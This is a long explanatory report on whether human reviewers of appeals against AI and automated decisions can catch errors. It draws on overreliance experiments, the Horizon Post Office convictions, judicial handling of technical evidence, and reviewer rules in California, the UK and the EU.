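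The same researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half misunderstood what the scores on the charts represented. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to call the model ready for use. For some participants, the researchers had scrambled the labels so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few said that anything was wrong with it.

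A technical background can also bring its own mistakes. In another experiment, 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no knowledge of AI watched three robots make the same moves. One robot gave reasons for its moves, another only announced them, and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, the AI students more so. This suggests that reviewers with technical training could be too impressed by a precise-looking score, though the experiment measured impressions and doesn't show that the students would have missed more errors.

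None of these people had studied the model before the experiment. They had only general AI literacy, and researchers often measure even that by asking people to rate themselves. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants rated statements such as whether they could use AI skilfully in their daily work. They averaged 5.17 out of 7 on the seven items that the researchers kept. Someone could give every item the top rating without knowing any of the inputs to the model that refused a loan. A skilled person and an overconfident one could also get the same score. An organisation that chose its reviewers with a questionnaire like this would learn little about whether they could find a wrong refusal.

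A reviewer also needs to recognise when a question is beyond them, so that they can ask a specialist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. The study used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the effect may differ with a system that is usually right. The paper leaves open whether teaching people how and when language models fail would help.

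*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends such teaching, along with plain reports of how a model is likely to behave. It notes that a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users, which seems right and applies to reviewers too. But a trial would have to show that the recommendation works.

### Knowing the field

Domain expertise has given some protection against bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers answered questions about tutoring, some of them with an AI's suggestions. When the AI showed a wrong answer with no explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the online workers. Without AI suggestions, both groups made fewer mistakes on these questions and did not differ significantly. So the tutors' expertise mainly helped them resist the AI's wrong answers, though many were still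 misled. When the AI gave written reasons for its answer, without highlighting the relevant text, the tutors had no significant advantage.

Judges are closer to appeal reviewers, because they decide about individuals after hearing an argument. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on how judges respond to algorithmic predictions about defendants, such as the risk of reoffending or failing to appear in court. They conclude that the predictions have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In the first randomised trial in a real court, judges followed the recommendation about 70% of the time. Their decisions were too harsh, or too lenient, about as often as in cases where they had no recommendation.

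These judges clearly did not accept whatever the machine produced. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore a useful system after seeing it make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks with an answer that someone could in principle check, such as flying a plane or diagnosing a disease, and aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do. If this pattern holds for appeals, a reviewer might be too ready to accept a system's reading of a scan and too ready to dismiss its prediction that a borrower will default.

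*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that the officials are careless, since the first covers all prisoners and the second only those rated high risk. But the officials don't see the 18% figure when they use the system, and a reviewer of a high-risk rating would want to know it.

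Whether overriding the algorithm helps depends on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Angelova and colleagues on bail decisions by 62 judges, a few of whom did better than the algorithm. The better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm didn't have. They were less likely than the others to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges also used facts from outside the algorithm, but they tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

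Both groups believed they had found a circumstance the model had missed, but only one had. An appellant's file will usually contain several facts that the model ignored, and a reviewer has to know which of them matter. That takes knowledge of the field, preferably backed by data. Without that knowledge, an override can also introduce prejudice. In Stevenson and Doleac's research on sentencing, which the review also covers, judges who departed from the algorithm's advice gave longer sentences to Black defendants.

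Nearly all the good studies in the review concern American courts and a few prediction tools, most of them simple points systems. The studies compare judges who have a score with judges who don't, so they don't show whether judges who understood the score well used it better.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If people anchor on the machine's answer, they might do better to form their own opinion first. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain who had no legal expertise. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They saw a fictitious AI system's verdict either before or after making their own judgment. The verdict matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The participants knew the case, but nobody told them how often the system was wrong.

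In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong verdict got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But the people who had judged first then saw the verdict too, and had to confirm or change it. After that, only 43% of them were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group.

Few people in either group had come to agree with the AI. Of the 150 participants, 25 ended up with its wrong verdict, while the AI made 67 unsure enough to choose "medium". Such doubt could decide an appeal. If the appellant has to prove that the decision was wrong, a reviewer who can't make up their mind will uphold it.

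A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, used clearer evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had already seen it put it at 28. Yet once everyone had seen the verdicts, only about 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases the AI had got wrong.

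Judging first had helped more in the housing experiment, perhaps because people could see their own estimate on the screen as they made their final one, though the tasks differed in many other ways. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human decide first and use the AI for a second opinion, with a third party settling any disagreement. An appeal reviewer could be that third party.

However, reviewers can't judge an appeal entirely afresh. They know which way the system decided, because people rarely appeal a decision in their favour. An organisation could still withhold the score and the stated reasons until the reviewer has read the file and written down a first opinion. The experiments give some support for this, but they also suggest that reviewers may abandon that opinion once they see the score and reasons.

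### How good a reviewer has to be

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%, for a total of 30.5%. This means they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. The gap of 11 percentage points measures how well they could tell good advice from bad.

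The researchers also varied how the advice was presented. In one condition, people rejected 44% of wrong advice and 32% of right advice. In another, they rejected 35% and 23%. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI's advice, but the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and right advice was about 12 points in both conditions.

These participants would have done better to accept all the advice. It was right 75% of the time, but their final answers were right only 64% of the time. This doesn't show that appeals should go without human reviewers, because a reviewer of appeals sees only the decisions that somebody has challenged, and those are probably wrong more often.

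Suppose a reviewer this accurate hears appeals and overturns 39% of wrong decisions and 28% of right ones. The table shows how the results depend on the share of appeals that concern wrong decisions.

| Appealed decisions that are wrong | Correct results if the reviewer upholds everything | Correct results after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 69% |
| 25% | 75% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 75% | 25% | 47% |

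The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but does harm in the first two and good in the last two. The break-even point comes when about 42% of the appealed refusals were wrong. It falls to 19% if wrongly upholding a refusal is three times as bad as wrongly reversing one, which may be reasonable when the refusal concerns medical care. A mediocre reviewer can therefore be worth having if appellants know when they have a case, but may make things worse if they appeal more or less at random.

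The calculation assumes that people would be as good at judging appeals as they were at judging advice. They might be better, because appeals come with arguments. They might also be worse, because the organisation may correct the mistakes that are easiest to spot as soon as somebody complains, before an outside reviewer sees them.

### What the appellant's argument adds

The warning in the housing experiment is the closest thing in this research to an appellant's argument. It identified the flat's unusual feature, with a request to take it into account, and people did. An appellant who writes "I live alone and cannot stand up" does much the same for a reviewer who might otherwise look only at a predicted length of stay, and the reviewer can see why this matters without understanding the model.

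But the researchers showed their warning only for flats that the model had badly overpriced, so the experiment didn't test whether people would ignore a misleading one. This matters for appeals because appellants with weak cases also say that their circumstances are unusual. An appellant who doesn't know which fact matters also can't point it out.

Knowing where a particular model fails could improve decisions even if the reviewer gets no better at reading files. Suppose that 60% of a benefits system's refusals are wrong for people with a certain diagnosis, but only 10% for everyone else. A reviewer with the ability measured above who doesn't know this would catch 39% of the wrong refusals in each group. A reviewer who does know could send every refused applicant with the diagnosis for a fresh assessment, which, if accurate, would correct all the wrong refusals in that group.

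Real reviewers might not use the information as well as this calculation assumes. They might forget the warning, apply it to every disabled applicant, or assume that a case is sound because it isn't on the list. Neither the Allegheny screeners nor the people pricing flats had a list of known failures, so their results don't show what reviewers would do with one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares studies of how people respond to AI errors, includes an experiment that measured how many errors people detected in tasks from three fields, with and without descriptions of the AI's typical failures. Such an experiment is better evidence about model-specific literacy than one that shows people a formula, though its participants were using an AI's help with a task and had no appellant's argument to weigh.

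## How well have judges without technical training handled technical disputes?

Judges usually have far more time than the people in these experiments, and lawyers on both sides tell them what matters. Even so, British courts convicted hundreds of people on evidence from faulty software before one judge examined it closely. Fujitsu supplied the software, called Horizon, to the Post Office to keep its branches' accounts. Because Horizon was an ordinary accounting program, not AI, the courts had an easier question than in many appeals against AI decisions, namely whether money was actually missing from a branch.

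### How courts came to trust Horizon

Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered their sales and payments into Horizon. The program calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, partly over concerns that prosecutions might fail on technicalities. The Post Office had also wanted the change, according to the Law Gazette.

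The courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums it up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. A defendant only has to show that the software *may* have been faulty, and the prosecutor must then prove that it worked. This was hard for the subpostmasters because the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's files. They knew they hadn't taken any money, but their denials were weak evidence because a guilty person would also have denied it.

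Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters using Horizon evidence. People disagree about how much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed. A member of the House of Lords who proposed overturning it wrote that it had helped cause the Horizon convictions and other miscarriages of justice (Post Office Scandal, *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*). The law magazine The Justice Gap argues that the repeal of section 69 made prosecutions easier, but that admitting a record is not the same as proving it accurate, and asks why defence lawyers didn't challenge the figures. The presumption could still have mattered, because many subpostmasters pleaded guilty and a lawyer who expects the court to trust the computer may advise a client to plead guilty, but nobody can say how many convictions section 69 would have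 prevented.

Two earlier trials show what the courts were missing. In 2007, the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington and represented himself. Judge Richard Havery of the Technology and Construction Court was used to technical disputes, but he heard from a Fujitsu engineer and no independent computer expert. He decided that Horizon had been working properly and that a shortfall of about £23,000 was real. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's costs of some £321,000, which bankrupted him.

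Seema Misra, whom the Post Office accused of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, had a computer expert at her trial in 2010. He could suggest how Horizon might have gone wrong, but he didn't have Fujitsu's full records of its errors. A Post Office lawyer had received a Fujitsu document about one bug days before the trial, but the defence never saw it. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

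### What was different in 2019

In *Bates v Post Office*, about 550 subpostmasters sued together. The judge, Peter Fraser, held a separate trial on how reliable Horizon was. Each side had a computer expert. The experts could read Fujitsu's records of individual problems that branches had reported, and its "known error log", in which staff described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office had at first resisted handing over the log.

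Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". The next version was better but still had many bugs. Software faults had caused false shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

The Post Office's expert argued statistically that a bug was very unlikely to have caused any particular shortfall, because bugs affected so few of the many accounts Horizon processed. Fraser rejected the assumptions behind the calculation. Any argument that relies on bugs being rare is also incomplete, because theft is rare too, and a court has to compare the two. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce twelve accounts a year, or 144,000 in all, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 14, half of the people with a shortfall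 are innocent, even though the software gets 99.99% of accounts right.

The presumption was the same in 2019 as in 2007, but the evidence had changed. The claimants could get it only because there were hundreds of them and investors had paid for the case. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and the investors' return. Fraser was not a typical judge, since he had specialised in technology and construction disputes as a barrister. But Havery's court also specialised in such disputes, and Havery, who did not have the experts or the error log, reached the opposite conclusion. Two judges are too few to prove anything, but the comparison suggests that access to the records mattered more than the judge's background.

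In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It upheld the other three because it did not consider the Horizon evidence essential to them. For the 39, the court did not have to decide whether each shortfall was false, because the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems was enough to make the trials unfair. By the start of 2024, only about a hundred people, a minority of those convicted, had cleared their names in court. That May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions directly (Mayer Brown, 2025). Like the Arkansas ruling against the home-care algorithm, the Act helped people who had not appealed.

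### Reforming the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It suggested that any reform cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readings.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed bringing back section 69. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases. She withdrew the proposal and returned in March with a more flexible one. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew that too, because the minister preferred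 to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said in the same debate that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability, and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, was more worried. Its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft is meant to make people comply with two existing laws. One governs business records, and the other requires proof that information from a person was accurate if a computer statement depends on it. The second deals with false inputs, whereas Horizon's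 main problem was false output from correct inputs. The draft rules left the presumption in place, and they apply only to criminal cases, so they would not have helped Castleton. Arbuthnot had asked the minister to look at the civil rules as well.

Even section 69, which required a prosecutor to show that the computer was "operating properly", would exclude only some flawed AI outputs. The Arkansas software would have failed that test because it mishandled cerebral palsy. But a court that asked only whether the software worked would have admitted the hospital algorithm's scores, because the algorithm was predicting costs instead of health needs, as its developers intended.

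PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, goes further by calling for developers and prosecutors to prove that a system is reliable. It also calls for prosecutors to accept that a probabilistic system's errors can be important evidence for the defence. A court would then need to judge how often a system errs, as well as whether it has broken down.

### Tests of what judges understand

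Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993, federal judges in the United States have had to assess whether scientific testimony is reliable before letting a jury hear it. They should consider whether the expert's theory can be tested, how often the technique errs, what standards control its use, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. Many states use the same criteria.

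*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about the criteria for screening scientific evidence. Most supported their role in screening it, and most could explain peer review and general acceptance. But only about one in twenty clearly understood *falsifiability*, the idea that some possible observation must be able to show a scientific claim false. About as few clearly understood error rates. Roughly half felt their education had not prepared them for the range of scientific evidence they saw.

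The judges had to explain these ideas to an interviewer without preparation, whereas in a real case they could read the lawyers' arguments and look things up. A judge may also recognise an untestable claim without being able to define falsifiability. The result for error rates is more worrying for appeals against AI decisions, because organisations often offer an error rate as the main evidence for their system.

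In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff tested whether judges would notice bad research. They sent 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about a psychology experiment. In one version the experiment was sound. In others it lacked a control group, mixed up two possible causes, or used an assistant who knew which result the researchers expected. Some judges also read that a peer-reviewed journal had published the work. Neither the flaws nor the publication significantly affected whether the judges would admit the evidence.

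The judges were divided among so many versions that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Suppose 36 judges read about the sound experiment and 36 about one with a particular flaw. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second admitted the research, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual test. The judges also had no opposing expert to point out the flaw. The study therefore suggests that judges often miss bad research when they have to assess it alone, as Havery did in Castleton's case, but it tells us less about a case like *Bates*, where both sides had experts.

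Unlike those two studies, *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) examined judges' real decisions, in American competition cases decided between 1996 and 2006. These cases often depend on economic evidence, such as whether a merger would raise prices. Some of the judges had attended a course in basic economics. The paper found that losing parties appealed trained judges' decisions less often than untrained judges', but only in simpler cases. It also found that they appealed more often when a case involved complex economic evidence.

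That would make sense if a short course teaches enough to follow a simple argument but not enough to choose between two economists with rival statistical models. But judges choose whether to take such courses, and those who do may already be more careful or more interested in economics. Complex cases may also attract more appeals because more money is at stake, as Shavell's model would predict.

Counting appeals is also a doubtful way to measure the quality of rulings, because an appeal shows only that the loser thought it worth trying. Lawyers may think a trained judge's ruling will survive even if it is wrong, because it uses the vocabulary that appeal judges expect. Counting reversals instead would not solve the problem, since most appeal judges are also generalists. A better study would have economists reassess a sample of rulings without knowing who wrote them.

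### Does a fair trial require judges to understand the technology?

Custers (2024), in *A fair trial in complex technology cases*, argues that judges need enough technical knowledge to examine for themselves the claims made by whoever built or runs a system. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing in which neither side is at a substantial disadvantage, and the court must examine the facts that decide the case. A judge who doesn't understand the system has to rely on its builder or operator, which is usually the stronger party. Appointing an expert doesn't remove the need for this knowledge, because a judge who follows every expert blindly lets the expert decide the case.

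He illustrates this with three Dutch disputes. Former Uber drivers asked an Amsterdam court to make Uber hand over their data. Uber said that a system called "Driver's Profiles" did not contain profiles of drivers, and in 2021 the court accepted this without asking what the system did contain. An appeal court overturned most of the decision in 2023. It held that Uber had to give detailed reasons for refusing access, because Uber had nearly all the relevant information.

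In the second dispute, the city of Eindhoven had used a risk analysis to pick addresses to check for benefit fraud. Because the city could not explain clearly how the analysis worked, the court said it couldn't rule out discrimination, and treated the evidence from the checks as unlawfully obtained.

The third case concerned AERIUS, a government computer model of nitrogen pollution in nature reserves. The Council of State, the highest general administrative court, examined the model's assumptions, data and design choices in detail. It ruled that the government must publish these fully, promptly and without being asked. In 2019 it decided that the government could not base permits on the nitrogen programme, and many building projects stopped.

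Custers prefers the third approach, though he admits that it takes time and needs highly skilled judges. He thinks the Eindhoven court did too little, since a city with a lawful method could lose just because the judges didn't understand its explanation. That would be unfair, but in this case the city had failed to explain its method. The Eindhoven judges knew no more about the risk analysis than Havery knew about Horizon, but they made the city bear the consequences of their ignorance, while Havery made Castleton bear them. An appeals body that can't hire better-informed reviewers can still follow the Eindhoven court and place that burden on the organization that made the decision.

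Custers also overstates a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which he cites as meaning that judges must exclude technical evidence on subjects in which they lack expertise. As he describes it, the ruling applies when the evidence is both outside the judges' knowledge and likely to decide the case, and a party has had no real chance to comment on it. A court can give parties that chance without studying the technology. He also chose his three disputes as examples rather than drawing a sample, and they don't show that judges with more technical knowledge decide more cases correctly.

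The opposing view is that judges need good questions and good experts. Baker and Hobart (2025) take this view in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center publish for American judges. They write that judges "do not need to be coders" but should know enough about AI to ask the right questions at the right time and in enough depth. For example, judges need to know that flawed data can make a system inaccurate, but not how to label data.

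The two sides partly agree. Custers doesn't want judges to write programs either, and says that at a minimum they must recognise when they need an expert. He notes that lawyers with extra training in statistics still made mistakes such as the "prosecutor's fallacy", which confuses how likely the evidence would be if someone were innocent with how likely they are to be innocent given that evidence. The main disagreement is about what happens after a judge asks a good question. If Gatowski and colleagues are right, many judges would know to ask for an error rate but would misread the answer.

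### Trying the questions on a risk score

Baker and Hobart give judges four sets of questions. Suppose a city treats any fraud-risk score above 75 out of 100 as high risk, and it stops a woman's housing benefit because a model gave her a score of 82. She appeals, and the judge works through the questions.

The first set of questions is about how people are using the model and whether its designers built it for that use. The city submits the supplier's manual, which describes a tool for choosing whom to visit. Stopping payments before any visit goes well beyond that. The judge can see this without technical knowledge, and it might be enough to decide the appeal.

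The second question is whether the person deciding the facts understands the model's strengths, limits and risks, such as bias. The city says the model is 80% accurate, which could be true but misleading. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 claimants commit fraud, and the model flags 250 people, including 75 of the fraudsters. It is right about those 75 and about the 725 honest people it doesn't flag, or 800 people out of 1,000. But 175 of the 250 people it flags are honest. The judge has to ask what share of the flagged people committed fraud. Here it is 30%, so a flagged claimant is more likely to be honest than not.

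The questions in the third set are whether the output is authentic, relevant, reliable and material, and whether using it is lawful. They should lead the judge to ask for the woman's own data, which might show that the city had counted a lodger who moved out years ago. The judge should also ask whether the law lets the city stop a benefit on suspicion alone.

The fourth question is whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and whether there is a record that someone can review. Baker and Hobart wrote it about decisions by courts, but it applies equally well to decisions by a city. If the file shows that an official approved the score within seconds, the judge will know how much weight to give the city's claim that a person decided.

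The questions would probably not reveal a problem in how the model learned what fraud looks like. If two neighbourhoods each had 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom committed fraud, and inspectors visited 600 people at random in the first and 200 in the second, they would catch about 60 fraudsters in the first and 20 in the second. If the developers then treated everyone else as honest, the model would learn that people in the first neighbourhood were three times as likely to commit fraud. As with the hospital algorithm, the obvious checks would find nothing, because the model doesn't use ethnicity and its predictions match the records. The judge would have to ask how the fraud records were compiled. That question is easy to understand but hard to think of without some experience of such models. Baker and Hobart do say their questions are only a start and should lead to more specific ones.

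The Post Office could also have given reassuring answers about Horizon. It was using accounting software for accounting, it believed the system was robust, and it had printouts for every branch. Its answers would have sounded plausible until somebody asked for the known error log and gave it to an independent expert.

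## What does the law require a reviewer to know?

Most appeals against AI decisions go to an employee of the organisation that made the decision, not to a judge. That employee usually has no expert witnesses to question. Lawmakers have started to set conditions on who can review these appeals. Some rules require the reviewer to know something about the AI system, some require knowledge of a field such as medicine, and some require only that the reviewer has the power to change the result.

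### California: knowing how to interpret the output

From January 1, 2027, companies covered by California's privacy law must let people opt out when software makes significant decisions about them, such as whether to give them a loan or a home. A company doesn't have to offer this opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), sets the conditions in section 7221(b)(1) of its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). The reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the output" of the system that made the decision, and must analyse that output along with other relevant information. The reviewer must also consider what the person appealing sends in, and have the authority to change the decision.

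This rule requires the reviewer to understand the output of one particular system, so a general course on AI might not be enough. But the reviewer doesn't have to know which inputs the system uses, how often it is wrong or where it has failed before. The rule also doesn't require any experience of lending or housing.

An earlier draft of the rule called for a "qualified" reviewer. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency deleted the word because the rule now lists the relevant qualifications itself. The reviewer must know how to read and use the output and have the authority to act on it. Neither this rule nor a similar one about first decisions mentions training. National Law Review, in its account of the second rule, tells companies that reviewers must be "trained" to interpret the output, which may still be good advice.

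During the consultation, several groups asked for more. Greenlining (2025), a Californian racial and economic justice organisation, argued that the people who oversee these systems typically get little technical training, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to spot subtle bias or systematic errors. It wanted developers to be responsible for that. Other comments proposed that a human who takes part in the first decision should have to study the developer's "thorough description" of the system's logic, and have enough time and resources to do so.

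The agency refused, replying in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* that its standard was clear and "performance-based", and that a duty to analyse the output already includes spending the necessary time on it. A performance-based rule normally sets a result and lets companies choose how to reach it. That works well for a limit on factory emissions, because an inspector can measure them. Here the result is a reviewer's thinking, and the agency has not said how to measure it.

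Some businesses proposed that a reviewer with the right knowledge should not have to look at every individual result. The agency rejected this too, though it agreed that a reviewer doesn't have to examine "all" the information about a case.

### When a knowledgeable human removes the right to appeal

The regulations' definition of automated decision-making uses the same few words about interpreting the output. A system falls outside the definition if a human knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. The company then doesn't have to offer people an opt-out or an appeal, or explain the system's logic to them.

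Suppose a clerk at a lender confirms 200 software refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. The refused applicants have a right to appeal under these regulations unless she knows how to interpret the scores and actually reviews each file. The lender benefits from saying that she does both, and the applicants have no way to check. Critics raised this danger, and the agency answered that a company can't "self-certify out of coverage", because doing so would break the law. That is true, but someone would still have to detect the violation.

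Many of the people in earlier examples would have no appeal under the California rule. It covers businesses, not government agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a state's home-care algorithm. It also doesn't cover information that falls under the state's insurance code, such as the details of a claim after a house fire. Employers and colleges can use software to choose applicants without offering an opt-out or an appeal if they use it only to assess ability, it works for their purpose, and it doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The draft had required them to evaluate the software and have policies and training to make sure it worked and didn't discriminate, but the agency dropped those requirements to make the rule simpler to follow.

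### The UK: a bare right in the statute, and training in the guidance

In the UK, the law itself does not mention the reviewer's knowledge. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, replaced the old Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old article generally prohibited fully automated decisions with serious effects, while the new ones generally allow them with safeguards.

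Article 22A covers significant decisions made with no "meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain "human intervention" and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation, so they could define what a reviewer must know without a new Act.

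For now, the detail comes from draft guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends that reviewers be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's outputs, limitations, and risks". It also recommends giving them the data and original facts behind the decision, and keeping a record of how they reviewed it.

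This advice goes well beyond California's rule, because a reviewer who understood a system's limitations would know where it tends to fail. But it is weaker as law, because the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects organisations to do, and the advice on training is a "should". Under the guidance, an organisation must understand the rules or factors behind its decisions well enough to explain them, but it could meet that duty through its data scientists while the person hearing appeals knew very little.

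A companion page, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes the human involved in the first decision in almost the same words, but adds that this person should understand the system's "logic". Taken literally, the two pages mean that someone who approves a refusal should know more about the system than someone who hears the appeal. That would be a strange policy, and "logic" may have been left out of the description of the appeal reviewer by accident.

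The ICO once gave more concrete advice. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted reviewers to have "a healthy level of scepticism" and a sense of how often the system could be wrong. It is easier to check whether reviewers know an error rate than whether they understand "limitations", since an inspector could ask them for the figure. But the American judges' answers about error rates suggest that a reviewer could know the figure without understanding what it means.

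The guidance does not appear to be final yet. The consultation closed on May 29, 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions that the ICO also plans, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The code was presumably still to come in November too, since Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) has an article on what to expect from it.

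### What the ICO found at 30 employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment (Keystone Law, 2026). Most of the employers thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that many of the decisions were automated. Managers with a lot of applications often seemed to consider only the high scorers, and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the rest.

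In one case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green and shows a manager their answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as fully automated, so those candidates should get the safeguards in Article 22C.

This manager had the training, the authority and the candidates' answers, but the red candidates didn't get the manager's attention. More knowledge of the software might not have changed that. A reviewer on appeal is in a better position because somebody has complained about a particular case. But an employer that believes a human made the decision won't tell the rejected candidates about their right to human intervention, so they may not appeal.

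Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, and the ICO did not measure how many of the rejected candidates deserved to go through. It cites a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

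### The EU: authority, competence and a case about Uber

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human intervention in fully automated decisions with serious effects, but it doesn't describe the reviewer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued guidance that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes as requiring a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The ICO's 2019 summary of its own and the Board's guidance uses an equivalent phrase, "authority and competence", for the human who takes part in the first decision.

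These phrases could refer to skill or to authority. "Capability" might mean the ability to recognise a wrong decision, or just permission to alter the record in the computer system. In EU law, "competence" often means legal power. The Board also expects the reviewer to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, which suggests that it has some skill in mind, but it does not specify knowledge of the model.

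In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court came closer to asking for proof. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said employees in its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed and found that the human part had been little more than symbolic. One of its reasons was that Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge.

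The court did not say which qualifications would have been enough, or whether the employees needed to understand fraud, the software or both. Uber lost the point because it had not shown that the employees were competent, not because the court found them incompetent. Similarly, the city of Eindhoven lost because it could not explain its risk analysis. The Uber ruling isn't directly about appeals, since the question was whether humans had made the original decisions. But it would be odd if a company had to show more about the people who make a decision than about those who review it.

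Sometimes the reviewer works for a different company from the one that built the model. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency, which knows the model, would then have to provide the human review. That seems better than leaving it to the lender, whose staff may see only the score.

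The same court dealt with secrecy in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit too low. The court ruled that the credit agency must explain intelligibly how it had actually used the customer's data to reach the result, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

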